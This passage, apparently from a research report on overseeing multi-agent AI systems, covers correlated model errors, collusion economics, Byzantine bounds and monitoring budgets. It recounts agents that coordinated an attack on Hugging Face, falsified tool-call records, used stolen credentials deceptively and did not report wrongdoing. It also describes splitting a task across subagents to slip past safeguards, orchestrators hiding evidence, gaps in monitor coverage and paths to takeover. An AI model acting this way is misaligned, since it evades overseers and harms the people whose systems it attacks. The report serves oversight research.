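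An overseer needs several of these counts at once. Agents might act together mainly because they share a policy or state, while the counts of instances and trees show what they could reach if they did.

### Where the evidence would lie

The next table applies this to four cases. They differ in who is untrusted, and therefore in what an audit has to examine.

| Case | Possible harm | Where to find the evidence |
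|---|---|---|
| Untrusted orchestrator, honest subagents | Misleading briefs, harmful combinations of honest work, a distorted report to people | The orchestrator's transcript, and differences between the original request, the briefs and the final report |
| Honest orchestrator, one untrusted subagent | Whatever that subagent's permissions allow, plus any bad work that others accept from it | The subagent's transcript and changes, compared with another agent's work on the same task |
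| All instances on one untrusted policy | Anything the agents can do together, including covering for one another | Possibly scattered over all transcripts, so the overseer needs outside logs and reviewers on a different model |
| Honest instances led astray by messages | Anything within reach of the agents that read the messages | The shared state, and changes in each agent's behaviour after it read a message |

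The first two cases arise most naturally when a tree mixes models, as in Anthropic's research system, where the lead agent ran on a larger model than its subagents. If all 111 agents run the same policy, an overseer who distrusts the orchestrator because of its training has the same reason to distrust the workers. One instance can still go wrong alone, but only because of something in its context or chance.

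The last two cases can look identical from outside because many agents misbehave at once in both. One way to tell them apart is to start a fresh copy of the policy on the same task without access to the messages. If the copy behaves well, the messages are the more likely cause. The test is not conclusive, because a hostile policy might recognise it and behave well. Both causes can also operate together.

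Messages between agents can spread harm very quickly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one manipulated image set off harmful instructions that passed between agents in a network of up to a million. The number of steps needed for the instructions to spread grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, for example, 20 steps are enough to reach a million.

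### Individual risks and joint action

Let pᵢ be the chance that agent i commits a harmful act by itself on a given day. The chance that at least one of n agents does so is at most

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

This limit, known as the union bound, holds however strongly the agents' behaviour is correlated. With 111 agents and a risk of 0.1% each, the limit is 11.1%. The true chance is 10.5% if the agents act independently, and 0.1% if they always act together or not at all.

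Correlation therefore makes incidents rarer but much larger. Suppose a harm requires ten of the 111 agents to go wrong on the same day. If the agents are independent, the chance is about 5 in 10¹⁷, which an overseer can ignore. If they always go wrong together, it is 1 in 1,000. The individual risks add up to 11.1% in both cases, so the overseer cannot tell from the sum which case applies.

The sum of individual risks can also leave out a group harm. In the customer records example, one worker reads a database it has permission to read, and the other sends a file over a connection it has permission to use. Neither does anything harmful alone, so an overseer may correctly put both individual risks at zero, even though the two workers together can leak the records.

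Real agents probably fall somewhere between independence and acting as one. Let r be the correlation between two agents' harmful acts, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. If one agent acts, the chance that another particular agent also acts is

p + r(1 − p).

With p at 0.1% and r at 0.1, this comes to about 10%, a hundred times the usual risk. On average, 11 of the other 110 agents would act on the same day. For events this rare, even a correlation of 0.1 is enough to make most incidents involve more than one agent.

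### Why 111 agents may count as nine

Correlation also reduces what an overseer can learn by watching many agents. Suppose each agent provides one measurement with variance v, and any two measurements have correlation r. The average of n measurements then has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, whereas the average of m independent ones has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

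m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 111 agents and r = 0.1, the effective number is 111/12, or about 9. As n grows, it approaches 1/r, so even a million agents at this correlation would count as fewer than ten.

An overseer who watches all 111 agents for a day to estimate how often they misbehave gets an estimate about as reliable as one from nine unrelated agents. Nine measures how much information the overseer gets. The company still has 111 agents, each with its own set of permissions, so the number of adversaries isn't limited to nine.

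### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

To use the formula, an overseer needs a value for r. The available measurements mostly compare ordinary mistakes by different models, so they are an imperfect guide to harmful acts by copies of one model. They do show that models from different companies are far from independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, comparing over 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of rating job applicants. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

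Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to agree more. More accurate models also agreed more when they were wrong, even after controlling for company and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. An overseer who picks two strong models with different names may therefore get less variety than expected.

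In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for the effective number to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared each answer with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise this above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

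A majority vote among the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent models of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps across four datasets. Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" are disagreements with a divided human majority. Kohli adjusted for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed, but the adjustment explained only 7% of the gap, or 14% with finer groups. Two other sets of sentence questions and an answer-comparison test gave similar effective numbers.

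A larger panel adds little on this measure, but the result depends on what the panel is for. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models provided only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes when each answer counted as right or wrong. The panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people in how well it matched the spread of human opinion, and 4.2 to 6.5 in the variety of its errors. An effective number from one task should not be carried over to another, especially not from labelling sentences to catching sabotage.

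Models in a panel can make the same mistake even when another model in the panel gets the answer right. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

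### Reviewers with the same blind spot

The same problem affects monitors and audits. If three reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of harmful actions. If all their misses come from one shared blind spot, they miss the same 10%, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. Even if only half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three miss about 5% of harmful actions, fifty times the figure for independent reviewers.

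Agreement between reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In Kohli's main test, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%.

A reviewer can also share a blind spot with the agent under review. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers to mark other models' answers. The marking model inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted any wrong answer that matched its own. It also marked down more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. In an agent hierarchy, inflated scores would let harm through, while unfairly low scores would produce false alarms that each use up part of the review budget.

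Anderson concludes that monitors should always run on different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family. This is sensible, but the agreement between strong models from different companies suggests that overseers should also test for shared errors directly. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that such testing can help. They took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with weaker models whose mistakes were less similar. The variety of errors, measured as an effective number of people, rose by 25% to 56%, and accuracy also rose slightly. They did not test whether such swaps would help a panel catch deliberate sabotage.

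### The Byzantine fault bound

Computer scientists have long studied how a group of machines can reach a correct decision when some of them are faulty. The hardest case is a Byzantine fault, in which a faulty machine may behave in any way, including sending different false messages to different neighbours. The classical result is that a system needs at least 3f + 1 machines, or nodes, to tolerate f faulty ones, so four nodes can tolerate one faulty node and 111 can tolerate 36.

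If up to f of n nodes may be faulty, an honest node cannot wait for more than n − f replies, because the faulty nodes may stay silent. But the silent nodes might be honest ones with slow connections, in which case up to f of the replies it receives are false. Honest replies are sure to outnumber false ones only if n − 2f is greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f.

The theorem holds even if the faulty nodes conspire, but it requires that they always make up fewer than a third of the total. Engineers usually justify that limit by assuming that machines fail independently. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having several models approve an action, warns against applying the theorem to agents whose models belong to the same family, because one weakness can make them all fail identically. If each of 111 nodes has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that more than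 36 fail at once is practically zero. If they share one flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing, all 111 fail together 1% of the time, and voting can't help.

The number of faulty agents can also change during the work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the standard model fixes this number in advance, while harmful instructions can spread from one agent to the next. A system that starts with 36 faulty agents may therefore have 60 a few hours later.

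In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups of language-model agents often tolerated more malicious agents than the classical limit allows. On school mathematics problems, they usually still reached agreement when six of seven agents were malicious. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that nodes have only each other's messages to go on. The agents probably did better because they could work through a problem themselves and reject a wrong answer however many others supported it. The advantage would shrink on questions that agents cannot check for themselves, or where the honest agents make the same mistake.

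### Can safe agents make an unsafe group?

Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which is concerned with the risks of interacting AI systems. The foundation argues that the safety of individual agents often does not guarantee the safety of the group. A group may lack a good property that all its members have, or gain a dangerous ability that none of them has.

This could happen with corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown. If every agent stops when a person tells it to, but also takes over the work of any other agent that goes silent, the overseer can stop any agent but not the job. Anderson also cites a real case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, of a hacking group using Claude for espionage. The group had Claude divide the campaign into innocent-looking pieces and gave them to separate subagents, which got past safeguards that examined each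 piece by itself.

These examples show that testing agents one at a time cannot prove a group safe, but not how much danger a typical group adds. Anthropic found that teams of agents discovered about as many software flaws as single agents that used the same number of tokens. Anderson replies that real attacks probably benefit more from numbers, since many agents can do more before the defenders respond. The July incident does not clearly show safe agents becoming unsafe in a group, because the agents that found the message board were mostly trying to cheat already, though the group may have made them worse.

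Some limits on individual agents also apply to groups. If no agent in the company can release software and none can get permission to, the 111 agents cannot release it together. The argument that a group can exceed its members' limits is strongest for harms that combine different abilities or permissions, like the leak of customer records.

### Lasting risk from short-sighted agents

Hu and Mallen of Redwood Research have argued that groups of agents could create an indirect risk of AI takeover, even if each agent cares only about its current task and so may seem to pose little long-term danger. Anderson builds on their argument by describing three ways a group could become more dangerous than the agents that formed it.

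Groups of agents will tend to form around ambitious goals, because an agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources than it has and so has more reason to recruit helpers than an agent with a modest goal. Goals may also change while a group exists, and any new goal that requires more influence gives its holder a reason to spread it. When overseers or random failures break up some groups, the most persistent and best hidden are likely to survive. If records of their behaviour then enter training data, later models may learn to form similar groups. None of these processes requires an agent to plan beyond its own run.

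The July incident supports part of this argument. Agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck, the message board returned after a wipe, and later agents reused materials that earlier ones had left. But Anderson acknowledges that the group's goal stayed narrow. Similar agents with similar tasks finding the same solution again also explains the board's return more simply than the survival of the most persistent group does.

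Whether groups of agents grow more ambitious depends largely on whether ambition helps them survive. Ambitious groups recruit more agents and touch more systems, which also makes them easier to notice. If overseers break up the most visible groups first, the survivors may be those that attempt the least. Anderson considers it unclear whether ambitious goals spread more easily than modest ones when agents try equally hard to spread them. The argument that groups leave lasting traces is much stronger than the argument that they grow more ambitious. Even without growing ambition, lasting traces would make stopping the original agents an incomplete remedy.

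### Copies may share good dispositions

Copies of a model would share any good traits that training had instilled, as well as any dangerous ones. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out Anthropic's aim that Claude should be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent" and almost never lie. If this training works, it works for every copy at once. If each agent has a 0.1% risk of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident is 10.5% for 111 independent agents but 0.1% for 111 identical ones.

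Copies of a model don't provide separate evidence that its training worked, so if 111 copies behave identically, their good behaviour counts as one piece of evidence. Anthropic gives safety priority over Claude's other values because it worries that its attempt to instil good values will fail.

A second reply is that copies do not behave identically, because their contexts differ. In July, most of the agents that OpenAI started never used the message board, while nearly all of those established on it joined the attack. The agents on the board were not a random sample, since most had impossible tasks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the messages. But it suggests that r is not a fixed property of a policy. Agents with different tasks and no contact may behave fairly independently until a message or a feature of their shared environment gives them the same reason to act. An overseer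 who measures r under ordinary conditions could therefore badly underestimate it.

Hammond and colleagues suggest using a greater variety of models and introducing updates gradually, so that one flaw does not reach every agent at once. But variety also makes it more likely that at least one model is untrustworthy. If each policy has a 1% chance of being untrustworthy, using three independent policies instead of one raises the chance that at least one is untrustworthy from 1% to about 3%, but lowers the chance that all of them are from 1% to one in a million. A single policy is therefore better if one bad agent can do all the damage, while several are better if the harm requires most of the agents or if the overseer relies on honest agents to report the others. The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the policies fail independently, which is doubtful because different models often choose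 the same wrong answer.

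## What is lost when instructions and reports pass through other agents?

Honest agents can report dishonest ones only if their reports reach the overseer. In an agent tree, most of what the workers learn reaches a person through the orchestrator, and the person's wishes reach the workers the same way. Information can be lost in either direction. Economists have studied both kinds of loss in companies, where owners direct managers, who direct foremen, who direct workers.

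### How much intent survives each handover

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modelled a firm in which each subordinate carries out only a fraction α of what the superior intends. If α is 0.95 and there are four handovers, the fraction that reaches the bottom is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

About a fifth of the original intent is lost, even though each agent does nearly everything its superior asks. In the illustrative company of 111 agents, a request goes through three handovers, from a person to the orchestrator, then to a team lead, then to a worker. A worker that creates its own helper adds a fourth.

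Williamson assumed a value for α rather than deriving it. According to Mookherjee's survey of this research, *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009), Williamson was motivated by psychology experiments in which people passed information along a chain. Details disappeared on the way, even though each person believed they had passed on everything important.

In the model, this loss limits the size of the firm. A manager can direct only so many people, so a growing firm has to add layers. Each layer reduces what a production worker achieves for the owner, but the worker's wage stays the same. If a worker who followed the owner's intent perfectly would produce twice their wage, then with α at 0.95 the worker produces less than the wage after 14 handovers, and with α at 0.8, after four. The firm becomes unprofitable sooner than this because it also has to pay the managers.

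A flatter hierarchy has fewer handovers, but each manager has less time for each subordinate. Williamson modelled a manager's control as α = e^(−ks²), where s is the number of subordinates and k sets how fast control declines. If α is 0.95 with 10 subordinates, it is below 0.01 with 100 under this formula, so the orchestrator could not direct all hundred workers itself. Mookherjee cautions that Williamson's predictions about the shape of large firms seem to depend on this formula, and the right one for agents could be very different.

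The average also doesn't show which part of the intent is lost. Suppose a request contains ten requirements, and each has a 95% chance of surviving each handover. After four handovers, about eight survive on average, but the chance that all ten survive is only 13%. If the missing requirement is a prohibition, such as a rule against writing customers' phone numbers to a log file, the finished work may look complete. Losses near the top also spread to the agents below. If each of the ten team leads has a 5% chance of leaving the prohibition out of its briefs, there is a 40% chance that at least one lead omits it, leaving all ten of that lead's workers without the rule.

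Software can avoid part of this loss by copying the original request word for word to every agent. But that fills each worker's context with material meant for others, which splitting up the work was partly meant to prevent. A reasonable compromise is to copy only the prohibitions to every agent and leave the rest to the briefs. This only addresses careless losses, because a hostile orchestrator could pass on every prohibition and still write briefs that serve a different purpose.

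### Can supervision make up for the loss?

Calvo and Wellisz (1978) showed that the owner of a tall hierarchy need not lose control of it if the owner supervises it in the right way. In their model, each employee chooses what fraction of the week to work, and a supervisor may or may not check. An employee found to have worked only part of the week gets only part of the wage, while an unchecked employee gets all of it. Employees therefore work more when a check is more likely.

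Supervisors also need checking, but an owner who has found a wage and a rate of checking that keep production workers busy can use the same arrangement for supervisors at every level. If the arrangement is profitable enough with one layer, the firm can increase its profits without limit by adding layers.

This result requires that employees cannot tell when someone is checking them. Suppose the owner wants ten people to work 80% of the week. If they can predict the checks, they work only while someone watches, so the owner needs eight full-time watchers. The watchers need watching too, and eventually the owner runs out of time. If the checks are unpredictable, as in random audits, one supervisor may be enough for all ten.

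Supervisors in this model only check, whereas an orchestrator also decides what its subagents should do. Mookherjee describes a later model by the economist Yingyi Qian in which a firm's revenue depends on the efforts at every level multiplied together, which again limits the firm's size. Mookherjee objects that the model does not explain why a supervisor's effort should matter beyond its influence on the people below. In an agent tree, the obvious explanation is that even diligent subagents will do the wrong job if their brief is bad.

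Calvo and Wellisz also assume that supervisors honestly report what they find. If supervisors don't, more supervision may not give the owner more information.

### A supervisor that hides evidence

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) examines what happens when supervisors and workers can make secret deals. In its example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports to the owner, who sees only that the parts arrived. If secret payments are impossible, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed salary. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the owner can reduce the worker's pay when the report shows many faults.

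Suppose instead that the worker can secretly reward the engineer. Both are better off if the engineer reports fewer faults and they share the money this saves. In this extreme case the owner cannot learn anything from the engineer, however much the owner pays, and so has no reason to hire one.

The 1986 model is less extreme because the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Mookherjee sets out the steps, to which the numbers here are an addition:

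1. Conditions are either good or bad, and only the worker is sure which. When they are good, the worker can slack off, deliver the output expected in bad conditions and blame the conditions.
2. To prevent this, the principal (the person at the top) pays a bonus of, say, 100 for high output.
3. The principal hires a supervisor, who sometimes finds proof that conditions are good. With this proof, the principal can demand high output without paying the bonus.
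4. The worker would pay the supervisor up to 100 to hide the proof. A supervisor on a fixed salary has no reason to refuse.
5. The principal therefore has to make honest reporting worth more than the side deal, either by offering the supervisor a reward of at least 100 for proof or by reducing the bonus at stake.

The reward may cost the principal nothing on average. If the supervisor finds proof 30% of the time, a reward of 100 is worth 30 on average, so the principal can lower the supervisor's salary by 30. But a supervisor who dislikes uncertain pay will want extra compensation. The principal could cut the worker's bonus to 70 so that a reward of 70 is enough, but the worker would then have less reason to work hard. With such a supervisor, the possibility of side deals therefore costs the principal something even if the contract prevents them all.

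A worker might also pay the supervisor not to look at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this case to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore such deals if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. Otherwise they are a serious problem for an auditor, because a supervisor who never looked has no hidden evidence for the auditor to find.

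### Sending an outside auditor occasionally

In 1993, Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée extended Tirole's model by adding an outside auditor, who checks the reports of internal auditors who may be colluding with the workers. The outside auditor is expensive, so the principal prefers not to send one every time.

A simple calculation shows why occasional visits can be enough. Suppose hiding evidence is worth 100 to the supervisor and worker together, and an outside audit always exposes it and costs them a penalty of 1,000. The deal is worthwhile only if the chance of an audit is below 10%. In general, the principal needs

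q × F > b,

where q is the chance of an outside audit, F is the penalty and b is the gain from hiding the evidence. If the audit exposes the deal only half the time, q has to be twice as high. The calculation also assumes that the outsider will not join the deal and that the penalty matters to those who would pay it.

### The engineer who reads only the summary

In the login job, the shop's engineer corresponds to Tirole's principal, the orchestrator to the supervisor, and the subagents to the workers. Suppose a subagent finds that a login code sometimes still works after a customer has used it, but the orchestrator omits this from its summary. The engineer sees a finished feature and a list of passing tests, and merges the change. The engineer could have found the omission by comparing the subagent's transcript with the summary, as an outside auditor would.

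An orchestrator can write that all tests passed whether or not they did, but forging a result is much harder if the engineer's own system runs the tests and records the outcome. An overseer who accepts only claims backed by such records rules out most forgery, though the orchestrator can still hide evidence by leaving it out. The records need to come from a system that the agents cannot alter, since some agents in the July attack on Hugging Face falsified records of their own tool calls.

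Wijk and colleagues, who investigated that attack, ended up relying on summaries themselves. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed large nested trees of subagents and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice such errors, and they expect that others remain.

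An agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had another agent review the case, which made the account less accurate. It suggested that the first write-up might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

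Wijk and colleagues saw no specific evidence that either agent had intentionally played down the deception. They found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. But they could not rule out deliberate misreporting, particularly because GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. Better prompts helped somewhat. Delegating the analysis was still sensible, because the investigators could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without it.

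### Agents are trained, not paid

Tirole's remedy is to offer the supervisor more than the worker can. This doesn't carry over easily to AI agents, because an agent has no salary to raise or savings to lose. The closest equivalent is reward during training, when a developer could reward an orchestrator for accurate reports, including reports that make its own work look bad. But training happens before the job the overseer is worried about, and a policy that learned to report honestly when checked may behave differently when it expects no check.

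The advice to reduce the stakes carries over better. If training rewards an orchestrator for how successful its summary sounds, it benefits from leaving out bad news. Rewarding it for results that the developer measures independently removes much of that incentive.

Side deals may also be unnecessary among copies of one policy. People who collude need a secret way to pay each other and a reason to trust each other's promises. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort analyse how the cost of such a deal depends on the amount at stake and the accuracy of the supervision in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*. Higher costs help the principal, because the supervisor receives less than the worker gives up. If two copies already want the same thing, there is no bribe for the principal to outbid.

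The agents in the July attack rarely traded favours. In one of the few exceptions, an agent offered to watch over another's modified test program if the other agent did the same for it. Agents can therefore support each other without the payments or promises that an investigator of human collusion would look for.

Copies of an agent may not always cover for each other, because they may all be honest or have different tasks. Economic models are most useful when agents' aims conflict and least useful when hostile copies share an aim.

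### Ray's model of a supervised AI team

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, applies this kind of economics directly to AI. A system designer chooses how many agents to use and how strongly to reward them. The designer cannot see what each agent does and observes only a noisy measure of the team's total output,

y = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ + noise,

where eᵢ is the effort of agent i. The variance of the noise is G(n)σ², which grows faster than in proportion to the number of agents n. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus b for every unit of y. A larger b encourages effort, but it also exposes the agents to more noise in their pay. Ray assumes that they dislike this and need compensation for it.

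Ray shows that when measurement gets noisier, a designer who can change both the incentive b and the team size n should reduce n, which makes the remaining agents' output easier to measure. If G(n) is proportional to a power of n, the best b doesn't change. For example, if G(n) is proportional to n², quadrupling the noise variance halves the best team size.

Ray then adds a supervisor, possibly another AI, that can exert effort m to reduce the variance to G(n)σ²/m. The supervisor's pay also depends on y, so it monitors to make its own pay less uncertain. This benefits the workers too, because their pay depends on the same measure. Ray also finds that the best supervisors should work with the best workers. By that reasoning, a developer that upgrades its workers should consider upgrading their supervisor at the same time.

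The model relies on the strong assumptions that workers are identical, respond to rewards and dislike risk. Ray defends the last assumption by suggesting that a machine with very low pay could run out of budget and shut down. Language-model agents are not usually paid according to their output, so the formulas for b do not describe today's systems. The advice to use smaller teams when their work is hard to measure is more plausible, and does not really depend on the pay scheme.

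A greater limitation for control is that Ray's supervisor cannot lie. It can only make the measurement more or less precise. If an orchestrator could also change the result before the designer saw it, the designer would need some way to check the report before treating the orchestrator's effort as a benefit.

### Can subagents be witnesses against their orchestrator?

The orchestrator's summary may leave out information that its subagents have, such as the brief each one received and the report it sent back. An overseer can use the logs to compare each brief with the original request and each report with the final summary, even if no subagent detected anything suspicious.

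A subagent could also raise an alarm itself. Suppose the orchestrator sends a suspicious brief to its ten team leads and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one report is 65%, but if the leads are copies that all respond in the same way, the chance stays at 10%.

The orchestrator decides what each subagent sees, so it can divide a harmful job into tasks that each look harmless. If a subagent refuses, the orchestrator can create another and reword the request. Even if each new subagent has a 90% chance of refusing, the orchestrator has a better than even chance of finding a willing one within seven attempts. An overseer should receive refusals directly, because the orchestrator may not report them.

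Some economic research suggests ways to make reports more reliable. Mookherjee describes a model in which supervisors' areas of responsibility overlap, so the owner can compare neighbouring supervisors' reports. An overseer could have two subagents examine the same work and report separately. Felli, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that a principal can discourage side deals by compensating a party that rejects one and reports what it learned in the negotiations. A subagent that is asked to hide something can forward the request to the overseer as evidence.

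A subagent that sees only its own task may mistake a legitimate instruction for a harmful one and report it, and an untrusted subagent could falsely accuse an honest orchestrator to waste audits or get it shut down. The overseer should therefore check the logs before acting on a report.

### What agents did when they noticed wrongdoing

The July attack provides some evidence of what agents do when they witness misconduct and nobody has prepared them to report it. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person to hacking, cheating or other unwanted behaviour. They found between three and six real cases, and the agents didn't alert anyone in any of them.

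An AI agent that analysed these cases identified several reasons why the agents did not alert a person. One agent noticed exposed credentials and considered reporting them, but decided this was not its task. Others saw no way to reach a person and did not look for one. Some posted their concern on the message board instead. For example, an agent that found a private key in a log called on the other agents to contain the problem urgently.

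Subagents may still be useful as witnesses despite these discouraging results. Most agents in the sample were already trying to cheat, and they had no obvious reporting channel. We can't tell from the investigation how often an honest subagent would use a channel that its developer had provided and trained it to use.

Agents sometimes did restrain one another. One agent, which had access to an email account through a computer the group had broken into, considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected was apparently the same one that had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials. It restrained a peer, but only within a group that was already breaking the rules.

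### Written rules about instructions from other agents

Developers now tell their models when to obey other agents. Claude's Constitution bases authority on an agent's role, whether a person or an AI fills it. An orchestrator has the same standing toward its subagents as a business or user, so a subagent should normally follow the orchestrator's instructions. Subagents' reports count as information rather than commands, as do instructions from any other agent that has no authority over Claude in that conversation.

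The constitution also limits what an orchestrator can authorise. If an agent relays an approval it could not give, Claude should treat the message as a report that the approval exists, rather than as the approval itself. Authority cannot grow as it passes down the chain. If the orchestrator in the login job tells a subagent that the shop has agreed to switch off its security logs, the subagent should look for confirmation before doing something so consequential. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse instructions meant to evade human oversight, and to tell a person about them where it can.

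OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's, then the user's. Text inside tool outputs, files and quotations has no authority by default, although someone with authority can grant it some. An agent that finds a note in a package repository would therefore treat it as information, even if it is worded as an order.

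Under both sets of rules, the authority of an orchestrator's brief depends on how the software connecting the agents delivers it. The brief carries a user's authority if it arrives as a user's message and none if it arrives as the output of a tool. A subagent also can't confirm an approval unless it can see the original request or contact the person who made it.

In July, agents gave much more weight to messages from their peers. One agent, deciding whether to risk its run for an experiment, reasoned, "We should obey collective." Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken requests on the message board as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told them that training to work with other agents could explain this, but the investigation did not test that explanation. If it is right, training agents to cooperate can weaken the distinction that the written rules depend on, unless the training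 also includes peer requests that an agent should refuse.

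## How far does a fixed monitoring budget stretch as agents multiply?

If agents might put their peers' requests ahead of written rules, the overseer has to check what they do, and every new agent adds more to check. Automated monitors read actions as they happen or soon afterwards, people audit a few of the cases the monitors flag, and after an incident investigators have to reconstruct who did what and why. Each of these has its own cost.

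Monitoring work grows with the number of actions, because each action adds text to read. The demand for audits grows too, because a monitor that wrongly flags a fixed share of harmless actions will raise ten times as many false alarms when there are ten times as many harmless actions. Reconstruction work grows with both the number of agents and the links between them, because investigators start with one transcript per agent and then have to work out which agents influenced which. The table shows what happens if the illustrative company grows from 111 agents to 1,110 and each agent stays as busy as before.

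| | 111 agents | 1,110 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| False alarms a day, at 1% of actions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Transcripts | 111 | 1,110 |
| Links, if all agents form one tree | 110 | 1,109 |
| Pairs of agents that could communicate | 6,105 | 615,495 |
| Audits a day | 200 | 200 |

The number of pairs grows a hundredfold, but this overstates the work of reading messages. The 1,200 or so agents on the message board in July could form about 719,000 pairs but posted only a little over 70,000 messages and files. A monitor can read each message once, however many agents see it. The pairs matter when an overseer wants to know whether a message changed another agent's behaviour, because any of the other agents might have read it.

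### The computing cost of monitoring

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the best public figure for the overhead of automated monitoring, which it estimates at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference compute is the computing that models use when they run, rather than when they train. For the illustrative company, 20% is the computing used by about 22 extra agents. If the company grew to 1,110 agents on the same monitoring budget, it would have to monitor each action with a tenth of the compute or leave nine-tenths of the actions unread.

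OpenAI limits the computing that monitoring requires by doing it in stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing at each successive stage. The investigators examine the agent's tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of its activity. The weakness of this design is that harmful acts the detectors miss never reach the investigators.

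The 20% is an average, and OpenAI notes that the extra computing needed varies substantially between workloads. It is a share of the computing that OpenAI monitors, not of all its computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company has not disclosed how much of its total computing the system covers, so the total amount of computing used for monitoring is unknown.

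A monitor's cost also depends on how much context it reads. Suppose an agent takes 90 actions of equal length. A monitor that reads each action alone reads 90 actions' worth of text. If it also rereads all the earlier actions each time, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 90, or 4,095 actions' worth, about 45 times as much. With rereading, ten times as many agents would cost ten times as much to monitor, but runs ten times as long would cost about a hundred times as much. Software can store and reuse some of the processing, so the real increase may be smaller.

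### How much do developers monitor?

Anthropic's figures show a similar trade-off between context and coverage. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the coverage for each type of traffic. Monitors that read only the model's output run on Claude Opus 4.6, and those that also read its input run on Claude Opus 4.8.

| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
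|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

At a share of 0.2%, the monitor reads one call in 500. But an agent's input usually contains the history of its run, so a monitor that samples a later call can still see an earlier act. If a harmful act stays visible in 90 calls, the monitor has about a one-in-six chance of reading at least one of them. This probably explains why roughly half of all tokens from agent software reach the monitors that read both input and output, even though these monitors sample at most a quarter of the calls.

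According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover all use of agents and can be disabled in simple ways. In a separate risk document, Anthropic says it hopes to improve its internal monitoring coverage.

OpenAI used to concentrate its monitoring on internal use of its most capable models and on their largest training runs. Since the attack on Hugging Face, it has required monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. The two companies' coverage is hard to compare because OpenAI's rules cover what it must monitor, while Anthropic's percentages describe what its monitors read.

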